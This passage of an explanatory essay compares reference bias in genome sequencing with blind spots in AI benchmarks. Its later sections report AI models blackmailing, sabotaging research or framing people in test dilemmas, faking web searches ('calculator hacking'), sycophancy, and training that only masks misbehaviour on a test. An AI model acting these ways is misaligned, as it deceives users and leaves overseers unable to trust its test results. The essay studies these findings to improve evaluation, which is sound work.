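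Keeping only the hardest items also raises the share of faulty ones. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 23% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but 85% of those that none of the 30 best entries solved. Among tasks that at least 90% of the entries solved, they flagged only 5%. A researcher who kept only the unsolved tasks to find the limits of current models would mostly keep tasks with suspect tests.

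If we treat the chosen model's answers as the reference, this filter does the opposite of read mapping. It discards items that the model answers well, while an aligner discards reads that fit the reference poorly. Genotyping chips are a closer genetic counterpart. Their designers keep sites because they vary, and so overestimate diversity. Similarly, benchmark makers who keep items because a model failed on them will overestimate how often it fails.

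## What happened when references and test sources were broadened

If a narrow reference makes a laboratory miss variants, mapping the same reads to a broader reference should recover some of them. Geneticists have tried this with references made from dozens and then hundreds of people. AI developers can broaden their tests too, but they have to gather new tasks, while a laboratory can reuse its old reads.

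### The first draft pangenome

Liao, Asri and colleagues (2023), in *A draft human pangenome reference*, tested the pangenome of 47 people on short reads from Genome in a Bottle's donors. They mapped the reads to the pangenome with Giraffe and to GRCh38 with BWA-MEM, then called variants from both with the same program. The pangenome reduced small-variant errors, including both missed and false variants, by 34% on average. For one donor, HG005, errors fell from 36,144 to 21,700.

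Adding people to the reference doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the aligner changed too. Regions where GRCh38 contains mistakes were also among those that improved most, so part of the gain came from correcting the old sequence. Adding reads from HG005's parents helped even more, and errors fell again, from 21,700 to 10,098.

The researchers counted HG005's errors only inside the trusted regions of truth set version 4.2.1, so the test may understate what a pangenome can do.

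The pangenome made a larger difference to structural variants, which are insertions, deletions and rearrangements of at least 50 bases. Liao and colleagues used existing short reads from 3,202 people in the 1000 Genomes Project to check which of the pangenome's structural variants each person had. They found an average of 12,439 per haplotype (the set of chromosomes inherited from one parent), 104% more than the 6,099 in the project's own list, which was made from the same reads with GRCh38. This increase is good evidence of matching loss, because the reads already contained signs of these variants. An earlier panel of only 32 people had raised the count to 9,227, about half of the total gain.

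Some of the additional variants may be false. About a quarter of the structural variants that the method reported in HG002's hard medical genes were wrong. The method also detects only variants that are in the pangenome, so it misses any structural variant that none of the contributors carried.

### Choosing whose genome to add

The second release of the human pangenome, from July 2026, contains the genomes of 230 people. *HPRC2* (Lucas, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule used to choose most of the new contributors from the 1000 Genomes Project. The rule is greedy, which means it makes the best available choice at each step without planning ahead. A program lists the common variants among the candidates (those on at least 1% of chromosomes) and crosses off any that the pangenome already contains. It then adds the candidate who carries the most remaining variants, updates the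 list and repeats.

The researchers then checked the result against a separate group, about 440,000 participants in the US research programme All of Us. Short reads had revealed 7.27 million common small variants in this group. We can divide the number of newly covered variants by the number of added haplotypes to see how quickly the returns fell:

| Haplotypes in the pangenome | Common variants covered | Average gain per added haplotype |
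|---|---:|---:|
| 88 (first release) | 91.92% | 76,000 |
| 460 (second release) | 99.43% | 1,470 |
| 932 (projected) | 99.9% | 72 |

Simple probability explains most of the decline. If a variant is on a fraction *f* of chromosomes, the chance that *n* randomly chosen haplotypes all lack it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ:

| Share of chromosomes with the variant | Chance that 88 haplotypes lack it | Chance that 460 haplotypes lack it |
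|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | under 0.01% | almost zero |
| 1% | 41% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 63% |

The first 88 haplotypes almost certainly include any variant found on a tenth of chromosomes, so later genomes can't add it. The remaining variants are rarer, so each new person carries fewer of them. When Lucas and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.1% instead of 1%, coverage rose only from 62% to 83% between the two releases. A random sample would need about 4,600 haplotypes to have a 99% chance of including a variant found on one chromosome in a thousand. The researchers also expect to need thousands of people.

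The 99.43% figure also covers only variants that are shorter than 50 bases and detectable with short reads. For one class of repeated sequence, the number of known versions grew by 60% between the releases, which suggests that many more remain to be found. Lucas and colleagues also caution that the 1000 Genomes Project and All of Us poorly represent people from Oceania and from East, Central and Southern Africa, and a greedy rule can choose only from people already in the candidate pool.

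Sampling more groups of people takes more than money. The Human Genome Diversity Project set out to sample groups around the world, but many Indigenous communities rejected it as extractive and disrespectful, which limited what it could achieve.

Greater coverage came with better variant calls. Compared with GRCh38, the second release reduced small-variant errors by 36% to 52%, depending on the sequencing technology. The difference between these figures and the 34% from 2023 can't simply be attributed to the additional people, because the new test also used newer software and version 5.0 of the Genome in a Bottle truth set, which is based on complete genome assemblies.

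The structural variants better show what the extra people contributed. The second release identified a median of 27,428 structural variants per person from the 1000 Genomes short reads. This was 9,339 more than with the first release, but only 2,742 more than with an intermediate pangenome that combined the first release with another project's genomes. The smaller increase is the fairer comparison because the intermediate pangenome and the second release both used T2T-CHM13 as their base, while the first release used GRCh38.

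A laboratory may also find a variant but have no standard way to report it. Most laboratories report positions on GRCh38, which has no coordinates for variants inside insertions it lacks. Lucas and colleagues created coordinates for these insertions and found a median of about 143,000 variants in them per person, 2.6% of the total. With short reads from nine other people, they could call only about 33,000 per person.

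### Variants the patient doesn't have

A larger reference can also cause errors. Suppose one contributor has a variant on chromosome 3 that makes the sequence there look more like part of chromosome 7. Reads from a patient's chromosome 7 may then map to chromosome 3, even though the patient doesn't carry the variant. *Gastric cancer genomics study using reference human pangenomes* warns that adding too many variants increases this risk.

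Leaving out rare variants is one remedy, but some patients have those variants. In *Personalized Pangenome References*, Sirén, Eskandar and colleagues (2023) instead kept the parts of the pangenome most similar to the patient's genome. Their program divides the genome into blocks of about 10,000 bases and counts short, distinctive sequences in the patient's reads. In each block, it scores the pangenome's haplotypes by how well they match those counts, then builds a smaller graph from the best ones.

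The researchers tried keeping 4, 8, 16 or 32 haplotypes, or choosing the best pair. Giraffe found more exact matches with more haplotypes than with the best pair. But it placed fewer read pairs in a plausible arrangement and assigned high confidence to a smaller share of its placements, so some of the exact matches were probably wrong. Variant calling generally got worse as the number of haplotypes rose, and the best pair gave 9.1% fewer errors than a pangenome without rare variants. *Leveraging human pangenome for improved somatic variant detection* applies the same remedy to finding mutations that people acquire during life.

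### A reference for one person

An intermediate option is a pangenome made for one population. Folland and colleagues cite studies in which such references reduced alignment errors and helped laboratories find more variants. In *Minimizing reference bias with an imputed personalized reference*, Vaddadi, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead build a reference for each person.

The method first maps a sample of the person's reads to GRCh38 and makes rough variant calls. It then compares these calls with a panel of 65 fully studied people, leaving out the person and any relatives, and imputes the variants that the rough calls missed. Finally, it writes the results into GRCh38 to make two personal sequences, one for each haplotype, and maps all the reads to them.

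On HG002, this produced 38.7% fewer errors than mapping to GRCh38 with BWA-MEM and 15.0% fewer than a pangenome graph. Vaddadi and colleagues also tested an ideal case, a reference made directly from the variants in HG002's truth set. The first two counts below are worked out from the percentages:

| Reference | Errors on HG002 | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRCh38 | about 29,900 | – |
| Pangenome graph | about 21,500 | 28% |
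| Imputed personal reference | 18,301 | 38.7% |
| Reference made from the truth set | 16,408 | 45% |

More than half of the errors remained even with the ideal reference. The mismatch between GRCh38 and HG002's known variants therefore seems to cause a little under half of them, and the rest have other causes, such as short reads that match several places in the genome. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues aligned one person's reads to a personal reference, about half of the severely skewed sites remained.

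The truth set was again version 4.2.1, and calls were scored inside its trusted regions. Vaddadi and colleagues found similar improvements with a newer benchmark based on HG002's complete genome, so the old truth set isn't solely responsible for them. However, the personal references lost their advantage in harder regions. Outside the trusted regions, BWA-MEM with plain GRCh38 had the highest F1 score, at 0.9166, just ahead of the best personal reference at 0.9147. In the hard medical genes, the pangenome graph scored 0.9544 and the personal references scored between 0.9445 and 0.9524. This is possibly because the method starts by mapping reads to GRCh38, so the rough calls may already contain some of the losses that mapping to GRCh38 causes.

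The most accurate version took about 34 hours to build the personal reference and map HG002's reads to it, compared with about 4 hours for the pangenome graph. A faster version took about 7 hours and was almost as accurate.

### More sources in an AI test

For an AI test, the equivalent of the haplotype table would show how many new kinds of failure each added source revealed. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* provides part of this, reporting that its agent's success rate was about four percentage points lower on issues from 85 added repositories than on issues from eight of SWE-bench's own. But the drop could come from new kinds of failure or just from more failures of familiar kinds.

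Among stronger models, Wang's participation ratio was 4.80 for 12 benchmarks and 5.71 for the more varied set of 31. The two sets covered different models, so the comparison is rough, but 19 more benchmarks seem to have added only about one direction. The ratio doesn't count failures, so neither result can be compared with the 1,470 variants that each haplotype added to the second pangenome.

Adding sources on a fixed budget also leaves fewer items for each. Suppose a developer can test 1,000 items and the model fails none of them. If all the items come from one source, the upper limit on its failure rate is the 0.3% calculated earlier. With ten sources and 100 items each, the limit for any one source is 3%. With 100 sources and ten items each, it is 26%. The 100-source test would be good at finding a source where the model fails badly but poor at showing that any particular source is safe.

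Broadening therefore has different side effects in read mapping and in AI benchmarks. A variant in the reference that the patient lacks can pull reads away from their true position and spoil results elsewhere. A test item that doesn't matter to the user doesn't affect the scores on other items, but it costs money and makes the overall average harder to interpret. Reporting each source separately solves the problem of interpretation, provided there are enough items from each.

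### Choosing benchmarks one at a time

Wang also used a greedy rule to choose among the 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark has a column in the table of correlations, and the rule asks how much of the table's variation the chosen columns can account for. In mathematical terms,

coverage = tr(PΣ) / tr(Σ)

Here Σ is the table of correlations, P projects onto the space spanned by the chosen columns, and tr sums a table's diagonal.

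In the invented example from earlier, algebra and geometry scores had a correlation of 0.9 and translation was unrelated to both. Algebra alone gives 63% coverage. Adding geometry raises that to only 67%, while adding translation instead raises it to 97%. The rule would therefore choose translation second, just as the pangenome's rule skips people whose variants are mostly in the pangenome already.

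Seven of the 12 benchmarks were enough for 90% coverage. Four of them appeared in more than 90% of 500 trials on resampled data: MuSR (reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following instructions) and MMLU (general knowledge). Wang recommends keeping these four and rotating the others.

The rule was useful mainly for very small sets. To test it, Wang measured how well a subset preserved the full ranking of models, on a scale where 1 means the same order. With two benchmarks, the greedy choice scored 0.71 and a random choice 0.53. With seven, the greedy choice scored 0.876 and random choices averaged 0.887, so a developer using seven benchmarks could have picked them at random with about the same result.

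The two greedy rules also differ in that the pangenome's counts variants that people carry, while Wang's counts variation in scores. Wang's rule could therefore drop the Java test from the earlier example, on which every model scored 30 points lower. Wang acknowledges that the analysis limits what benchmarks can distinguish, "not what models do".

A rule closer to the genetic one would count the new kinds of failure each source adds. Suppose small pilot tests reveal ten kinds of failure in source A, nine in B and four in C. Eight of B's nine also appear in A, but none of C's do. After choosing A, a developer should add C before B, because C adds four new kinds and B adds one. This rule is an inference from the pangenome's, and it would take more work to apply. Lucas and colleagues could choose people from existing genotypes, but the developer would have to run and grade the pilot tests first.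 A pilot could also miss a source's rarer failures.

### Tests made from the user's own work

The AI counterpart of a personal reference is a test made from the intended user's own tasks. A company that wants a model to repair its Java code could collect a few hundred of its past repairs and see how many the model reproduces. The test would cover the company's own code, and the company would know roughly how often each kind of task comes up. The sharp drop on C# repositories in the file-guessing experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests a company could learn a lot from even a small test of its own.

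The result would be less useful to anyone else. The company would also need a reliable way to grade the answers, whereas the method of Vaddadi and colleagues builds a personal reference without knowing the person's true sequence. Using the right source also doesn't guarantee the right measure. OpenAI tested its sycophantic update on ChatGPT users, but they may have rated sycophantic answers more highly.

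To measure the benefit as Vaddadi and colleagues did, a developer would use a public benchmark to choose a model, then test that model on a company's own tasks and count the failures that appeared only in the second test. Repeating this for many companies would show whether tailored tests are usually worth making.

### Searching for failures without a fixed test

Developers can also search for failures without a fixed list of questions. People have done this for some time. For example, graduate students wrote the questions for Blind-Spots-Bench. More recently, researchers have used models to search.

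*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained one model to generate questions that another model, which handles both images and text, would answer incorrectly. The trained model found 126 failures, and the best alternative method found 109. The trained versions also covered 11 skills that none of the alternatives did. For finding blind spots, those skills are more valuable than the 17 extra failures, which could all have been of familiar kinds. However, an AI model judged the answers, so some of the failures may be grading mistakes.

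Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, divided the search between two strategies. In the broad one, a model sees examples of the topics covered so far and writes a question on a different topic. In the narrow one, it changes the details of an earlier question to see whether the failure recurs. The search starts from benchmark questions, though users can supply their own. To decide which question to develop next, the program scores each candidate:

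score = failure rate + β × √(ln N / n)

*n* is the number of questions developed from that candidate, *N* is the number developed from its whole branch, and β sets how strongly the program favours unexplored candidates. Suppose a branch has produced 20 questions. One candidate accounts for 16 of them, with eight failures, and another for four, with one failure. If β is 1, the first scores 0.50 + 0.43 = 0.93 and the second scores 0.25 + 0.87 = 1.12. The program picks the second, despite its lower failure rate, because fewer questions have been developed from it.

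The searches found a broader and more detailed range of failures than fixed benchmarks did. But Huang, Jiang and colleagues limited the searches to questions whose answers software could check, which would probably have missed a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy. The model that writes the questions may also miss topics that users of the tested model would raise.

As with Blind-Spots-Bench, the results don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the search keeps returning to places where the model has failed. They also can't be used to rank models fairly. When the searches began with MMLU questions, the error rate was 47% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but each model was tested on different questions.

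### When the failures are hard to sort

An open-ended search can produce more failures than anyone can easily interpret. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to sort such failures automatically. They started with 14 tasks from 10 benchmarks, generated 347 new test environments for AI agents, and collected 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of model and software.

To find out whether a failure came from the agent or the task, the researchers built "sibling" tasks that kept the suspected cause and changed the rest. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet correctly but stopped without saving the required report, a sibling task could ask for a database query instead but still require a saved file. The researchers attributed the error to the agent if it recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three, and classed it as specific to the task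 if it never recurred.

This is a good way to check an explanation, but the threshold is lower than it sounds. The agent normally had three attempts at each task, and a sibling counted if the error recurred in any of them. An error that happens independently in 30% of attempts would appear at least once in three attempts about 66% of the time. With three siblings, it would pass the test about 73% of the time. The label therefore means that the agent can repeat the error in other settings, though most attempts may not contain it.

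The researchers grouped the 1,244 failures by cause and got 536 descriptions, which is still a long list for a developer to work through. The number of descriptions depends on how similar two failures must be to share a group, so another team could get a different number from the same failures. Neither the 1,244 failures nor the 536 descriptions show whether the tenth benchmark contributed as many new kinds of failure as the first.

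People who checked the descriptions accepted 90.0% of those assigned to a failure and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones.

Broadening a test by machine can also introduce faulty items. Huang, Ma and colleagues required each new task to have a reference solution that passed and to fail an agent that did nothing. Some invalid tasks still got through these checks, for instance because the scoring program accepted a shortcut. A separate AI reviewer caught some of them by comparing the instructions with the scoring program. Without that step, a search meant to reduce sampling loss would have added new matching losses.

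## Where genetic variants and model failures differ

Even the best reference leaves some reads unmapped. A laboratory still has those reads and can study them without knowing what they contain. But when a benchmark omits a kind of task, developers have no answers from that kind of task to study. Genomes and models also differ in how they respond to measurement, in whether anyone can list all the possible variants or failures, and in who decides what counts as an error.

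### Building sequence from leftover reads

In *Assembling unmapped reads reveals hidden variation in South Asian genomes*, Das, Biddanda and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed short reads from 640 people in 24 South Asian populations. They mapped the reads with Bowtie 2, kept those that failed to map, and joined overlapping ones into longer stretches called contigs. They discarded contigs shorter than 1,000 bases and any that matched known microbes.

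For the 601 people whose reads came from the 1000 Genomes Project, the amount recovered depended on the reference:

| Reference | Sequence recovered per person |
|---|---:|
| GRCh38 | about 2 million bases |
| T2T-CHM13 | about 550,000 bases |
| Pangenome of 47 people | 450,000–500,000 bases |

Most of the reduction came from completing the reference, and adding genomes from 47 people removed only about another tenth. About 70% of the contigs left over with GRCh38 aligned well to T2T-CHM13, so much of the leftover sequence was ordinary sequence from gaps and mistakes in GRCh38.

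The researchers repeated the process with ten people from each of 21 populations outside South Asia. The South Asian participants had 10–15% less leftover sequence than people from African populations and about 5% more than people from the other populations. Europeans had about as much as other non-African groups, although T2T-CHM13 resembles European genomes most closely. So the reference seems to lack this sequence mainly because it is a single genome, and less because of its ancestry.

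Long reads were available for 21 of the South Asian participants, and more than 85% of their contigs matched sequence assembled from those reads. Most of the contigs are therefore real human DNA. But only 40–50% of the unmapped reads matched, and many of the others are probably sequencing errors or contamination. Das and colleagues excluded two people whose unmapped reads produced more than 200 times as much sequence as other people's. The excess probably came from microbes and faulty reads.

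The 550,000 bases are also only part of what the reference lacks. With the same reference, another 37 people, whose DNA a different project had sequenced more deeply, yielded 1.4 to 1.8 million bases each. Even so, the method found a lot that standard software missed. Manta, a widely used program for finding large variants, reported no insertions longer than 1,000 bases in the 21 people with long reads. Das and colleagues assembled an average of 299 contigs that long per person, though they could place only 36 of them on the reference.

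Taliun, Harris and colleagues had already done something similar on a larger scale in *Sequencing of 53,831 diverse genomes from the NHLBI TOPMed Program* (2021). They assembled unmapped and misplaced reads, used the genomes of other primates as a guide, and found positions for 1,017 sequences that the reference lacked or misrepresented.

An aligner marks the reads it cannot place, so researchers know which reads to examine even when they don't know what they will find. A benchmark produces no similar record of the tasks it omits.

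### Replaying real conversations

Once a model is in use, its developer may have logs of what people ask it, which can include requests that nobody thought to put in a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses logs to examine new models. The researchers take ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying details and keep everything up to one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. AI graders check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies they flag is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

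The researchers compared these forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which also come from real conversations, but only ones in which a model had misbehaved. They looked at cases where the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations, which were an ordinary sample of real use, predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13.

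Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues then replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own release to see whether the errors came from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from the simulation, probably because it did not run the model exactly as the real service did. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 closely resembled the model before it. A model with new abilities might attract requests that the old logs don't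 contain.

Logs are missing some sources too. The researchers excluded business accounts, OpenAI's coding product, software that connects to the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for this purpose. People who gave up on ChatGPT because it served them badly would also leave few conversations in the logs.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, says the method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

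Failures in a log are not marked the way unmapped reads are, so someone has to recognise them. Williams and colleagues report that an automated search of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. But they ran the search afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the search would catch rarer behaviours.

Das and colleagues could work from public reads, but outside evaluators generally can't see users' private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. An outsider could use WildChat to estimate roughly which failures are common.

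### Training a model to pass

A person's DNA doesn't change because a laboratory chose a particular reference, but developers can change the software that analyses DNA, and some may have tuned theirs to HG002. Developers can likewise train an AI model until a failure disappears from a test, even if the model still fails elsewhere.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with tests that place a model in a fictional dilemma. The model has a goal and can reach it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then trained copies of it on different data:

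| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---:|---:|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

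In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training looks quite unlike the test. The last two models did about equally well on the test, but the one trained on advice did better on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. They consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect but not much less common.

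Unfamiliar situations alone were not enough. Claude had rewritten the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The advice data may therefore have generalised further partly because its answers were better.

Kutasov and colleagues also compare two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail on it, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

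Brandt and colleagues' list of unreliable HLA sites was no less accurate after publication, but a published list of a model's failures can quickly go out of date because developers may train on those exact cases. A test drawn from a new source can lose its value in the same way, so its makers may need to keep some items private or replace them regularly.

### Test items in the training data

Developers can also train on a test by accident. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized details of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had access to the answers and 15 turns to elicit any memorized details from each model, while another model checked that GPT-5's prompts didn't reveal too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Google's model did so for one Django task when the prompt identified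 the task only by its ID. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a filter meant to keep test items out of the training data. The filter indexes short runs of tokens from the test items, looks for an exact match of eight tokens in each training document, and extends any match it finds. Bowtie 2 finds a read's position in much the same way, starting from an exact seed, so both methods can miss a match when small differences break every seed. A few changed words can break every run of eight tokens, and the report acknowledges that the filter won't find paraphrased or translated items. A match missed by an aligner may remove a real variant from the results, whereas one missed by the filter leaves a test item in the training data, which may raise the model's score.

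In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded benchmark items. They counted a document as a duplicate if it set the same task as a benchmark item, set a broader task that included it, or supplied the key idea for solving it. They found duplicates for every task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

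Those shares may be too high. An AI judge examined 100 candidates per task from each of five datasets, and in a trial it flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. At that rate, the chance of at least one false match among 100 candidates is over 99%. A second model rechecked the flagged pairs, so the results depend heavily on its accuracy. Some matches are also unsurprising. For example, one MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, which many programmers have done in public code.

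The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the items in MuSR, the reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half, but stayed about the same on a related test of detective stories. The gain seems specific to MuSR, though this comparison is weak because the model was close to guessing on the detective stories.

Accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points when only four in every 10,000 training items were reworded copies. The researchers chose that rate to match what they had found in Olmo's data for other benchmarks. They had found no duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows how much leakage could raise a score, but not how much it has raised any published MuSR score.

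Exact copies seem to be much rarer than reworded ones. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a search for runs of 13 words shared between twelve benchmarks and samples from four collections of training text. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items had a match. But Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo's training sets. Olmo's developers have since fixed the error.

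### Coordinates for genomes and scales for tasks

Geneticists can estimate how much they have yet to find because they can count variants. Taliun and colleagues found 410 million small variants in 53,831 people, and 79% of them were missing from the main public database at the time. Yet only 0.8% of the average person's 3.78 million variants were new. Although most variants are very rare, any one person carries mostly common ones, so a catalogue can be far from complete and still include nearly all the small variants in the next person's genome.

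Shared coordinates let Lucas and colleagues give the percentage of common variants that the pangenome covers, but these coordinates have limits. Das and colleagues could find a position on T2T-CHM13 for only about 10% of their 199,564 contigs.

Nobody has a comparable list of the things people might ask a model. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words. Most of these are nonsense, and many of the rest mean the same thing, so counting them would not help. Testers need a way to tell which tasks are alike. Bohacek and colleagues used lists of concepts, but those lists depend on what one model represents.

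Another option is a text embedding, which turns a passage into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how close two passages are. Spiesberger and colleagues used one to find their candidates. Only 60% to 85% of the closest pairs, those with a similarity above 0.8 out of 1, were duplicates. The closest document was a duplicate for just 28% of CodeForces problems. For MuSR, none of the closest documents were duplicates, and training on them barely changed the model's score. Embeddings can help narrow a search, but a tester can't determine from the closeness of two tasks whether a model that can do one can do the other.

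In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) instead measure what a task demands. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for abilities such as logical reasoning and areas of knowledge such as natural science. They then used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on these scales. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. One small DeepSeek model scored 4.5 for quantitative reasoning. It solved 90.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which typically demand level 2, but only 13.3% of a set of olympiad problems that demand around level 4 or 5.

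The researchers then trained a program to predict from these ratings whether a model would get an item right. They measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.84 on items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. Two other predictors, which used the text of the questions, lost more accuracy on unfamiliar material.

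This is the most promising attempt at a common scale here, but its predictions are weakest on unfamiliar benchmarks, where testers looking for blind spots need them most. The scales also cover only what their designers thought to include. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the scales omit navigation, images and robotics, and that the benchmarks had few good items at the highest level. A Python task and a Java task could have the same ratings on all 18 scales, even if a model handles only one of the languages well. The scales also measure difficulty, and hard questions did not cause GPT-4o's sycophancy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that others could add scales for tendencies and values.

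### Who decides what counts as a failure

If a person inherited a C and a T and the laboratory reports two Cs, the laboratory is wrong. Geneticists may disagree about whether the T causes disease, but they can check whether it is there by sequencing the person again with another method. Some AI tasks, such as sums, also have a right answer, so people can correct a flawed answer key. Closer inspection could settle most disputes over SWE-bench Verified's over-strict tests, as it did for errors in the Genome in a Bottle truth set.

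Whether other results count as failures depends on what people want. In the sepsis task, a program that treated ten of the 100 patients would cost an average of $850 a patient, within the $1,000 budget, but would miss at least 18 of the 28 cases. A hospital that put its budget first might call that a success, while most doctors would call it a disaster. Collecting more patient records would not settle the disagreement.

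Developers choose such standards whenever they measure behaviour. Williams and colleagues report misbehaviour rates as the share of replies that their graders flagged under fixed instructions, and different instructions would give different rates. A calculator-hacking reply may contain the right number, but OpenAI counts it as misbehaviour because the model acts as if it had searched the web. A user who only wanted the number might not care.

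A developer's own standard can also be poor. Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing training examples with a preference model, a program trained to score answers by quality. This worked worse than using an AI judge with written instructions, and they believe the preference model was poor at judging proper behaviour in those dilemmas.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of their values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification they had learned. A reply that follows one specification may violate the other, and no measurement of the model can show which specification people ought to prefer.

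Broadening a test's sources therefore can't reveal a failure that its scoring standard doesn't count. But testers can rescore old answers under a new standard. If OpenAI still has the answers from its trial of the GPT-4o update, it could check them for sycophancy now.
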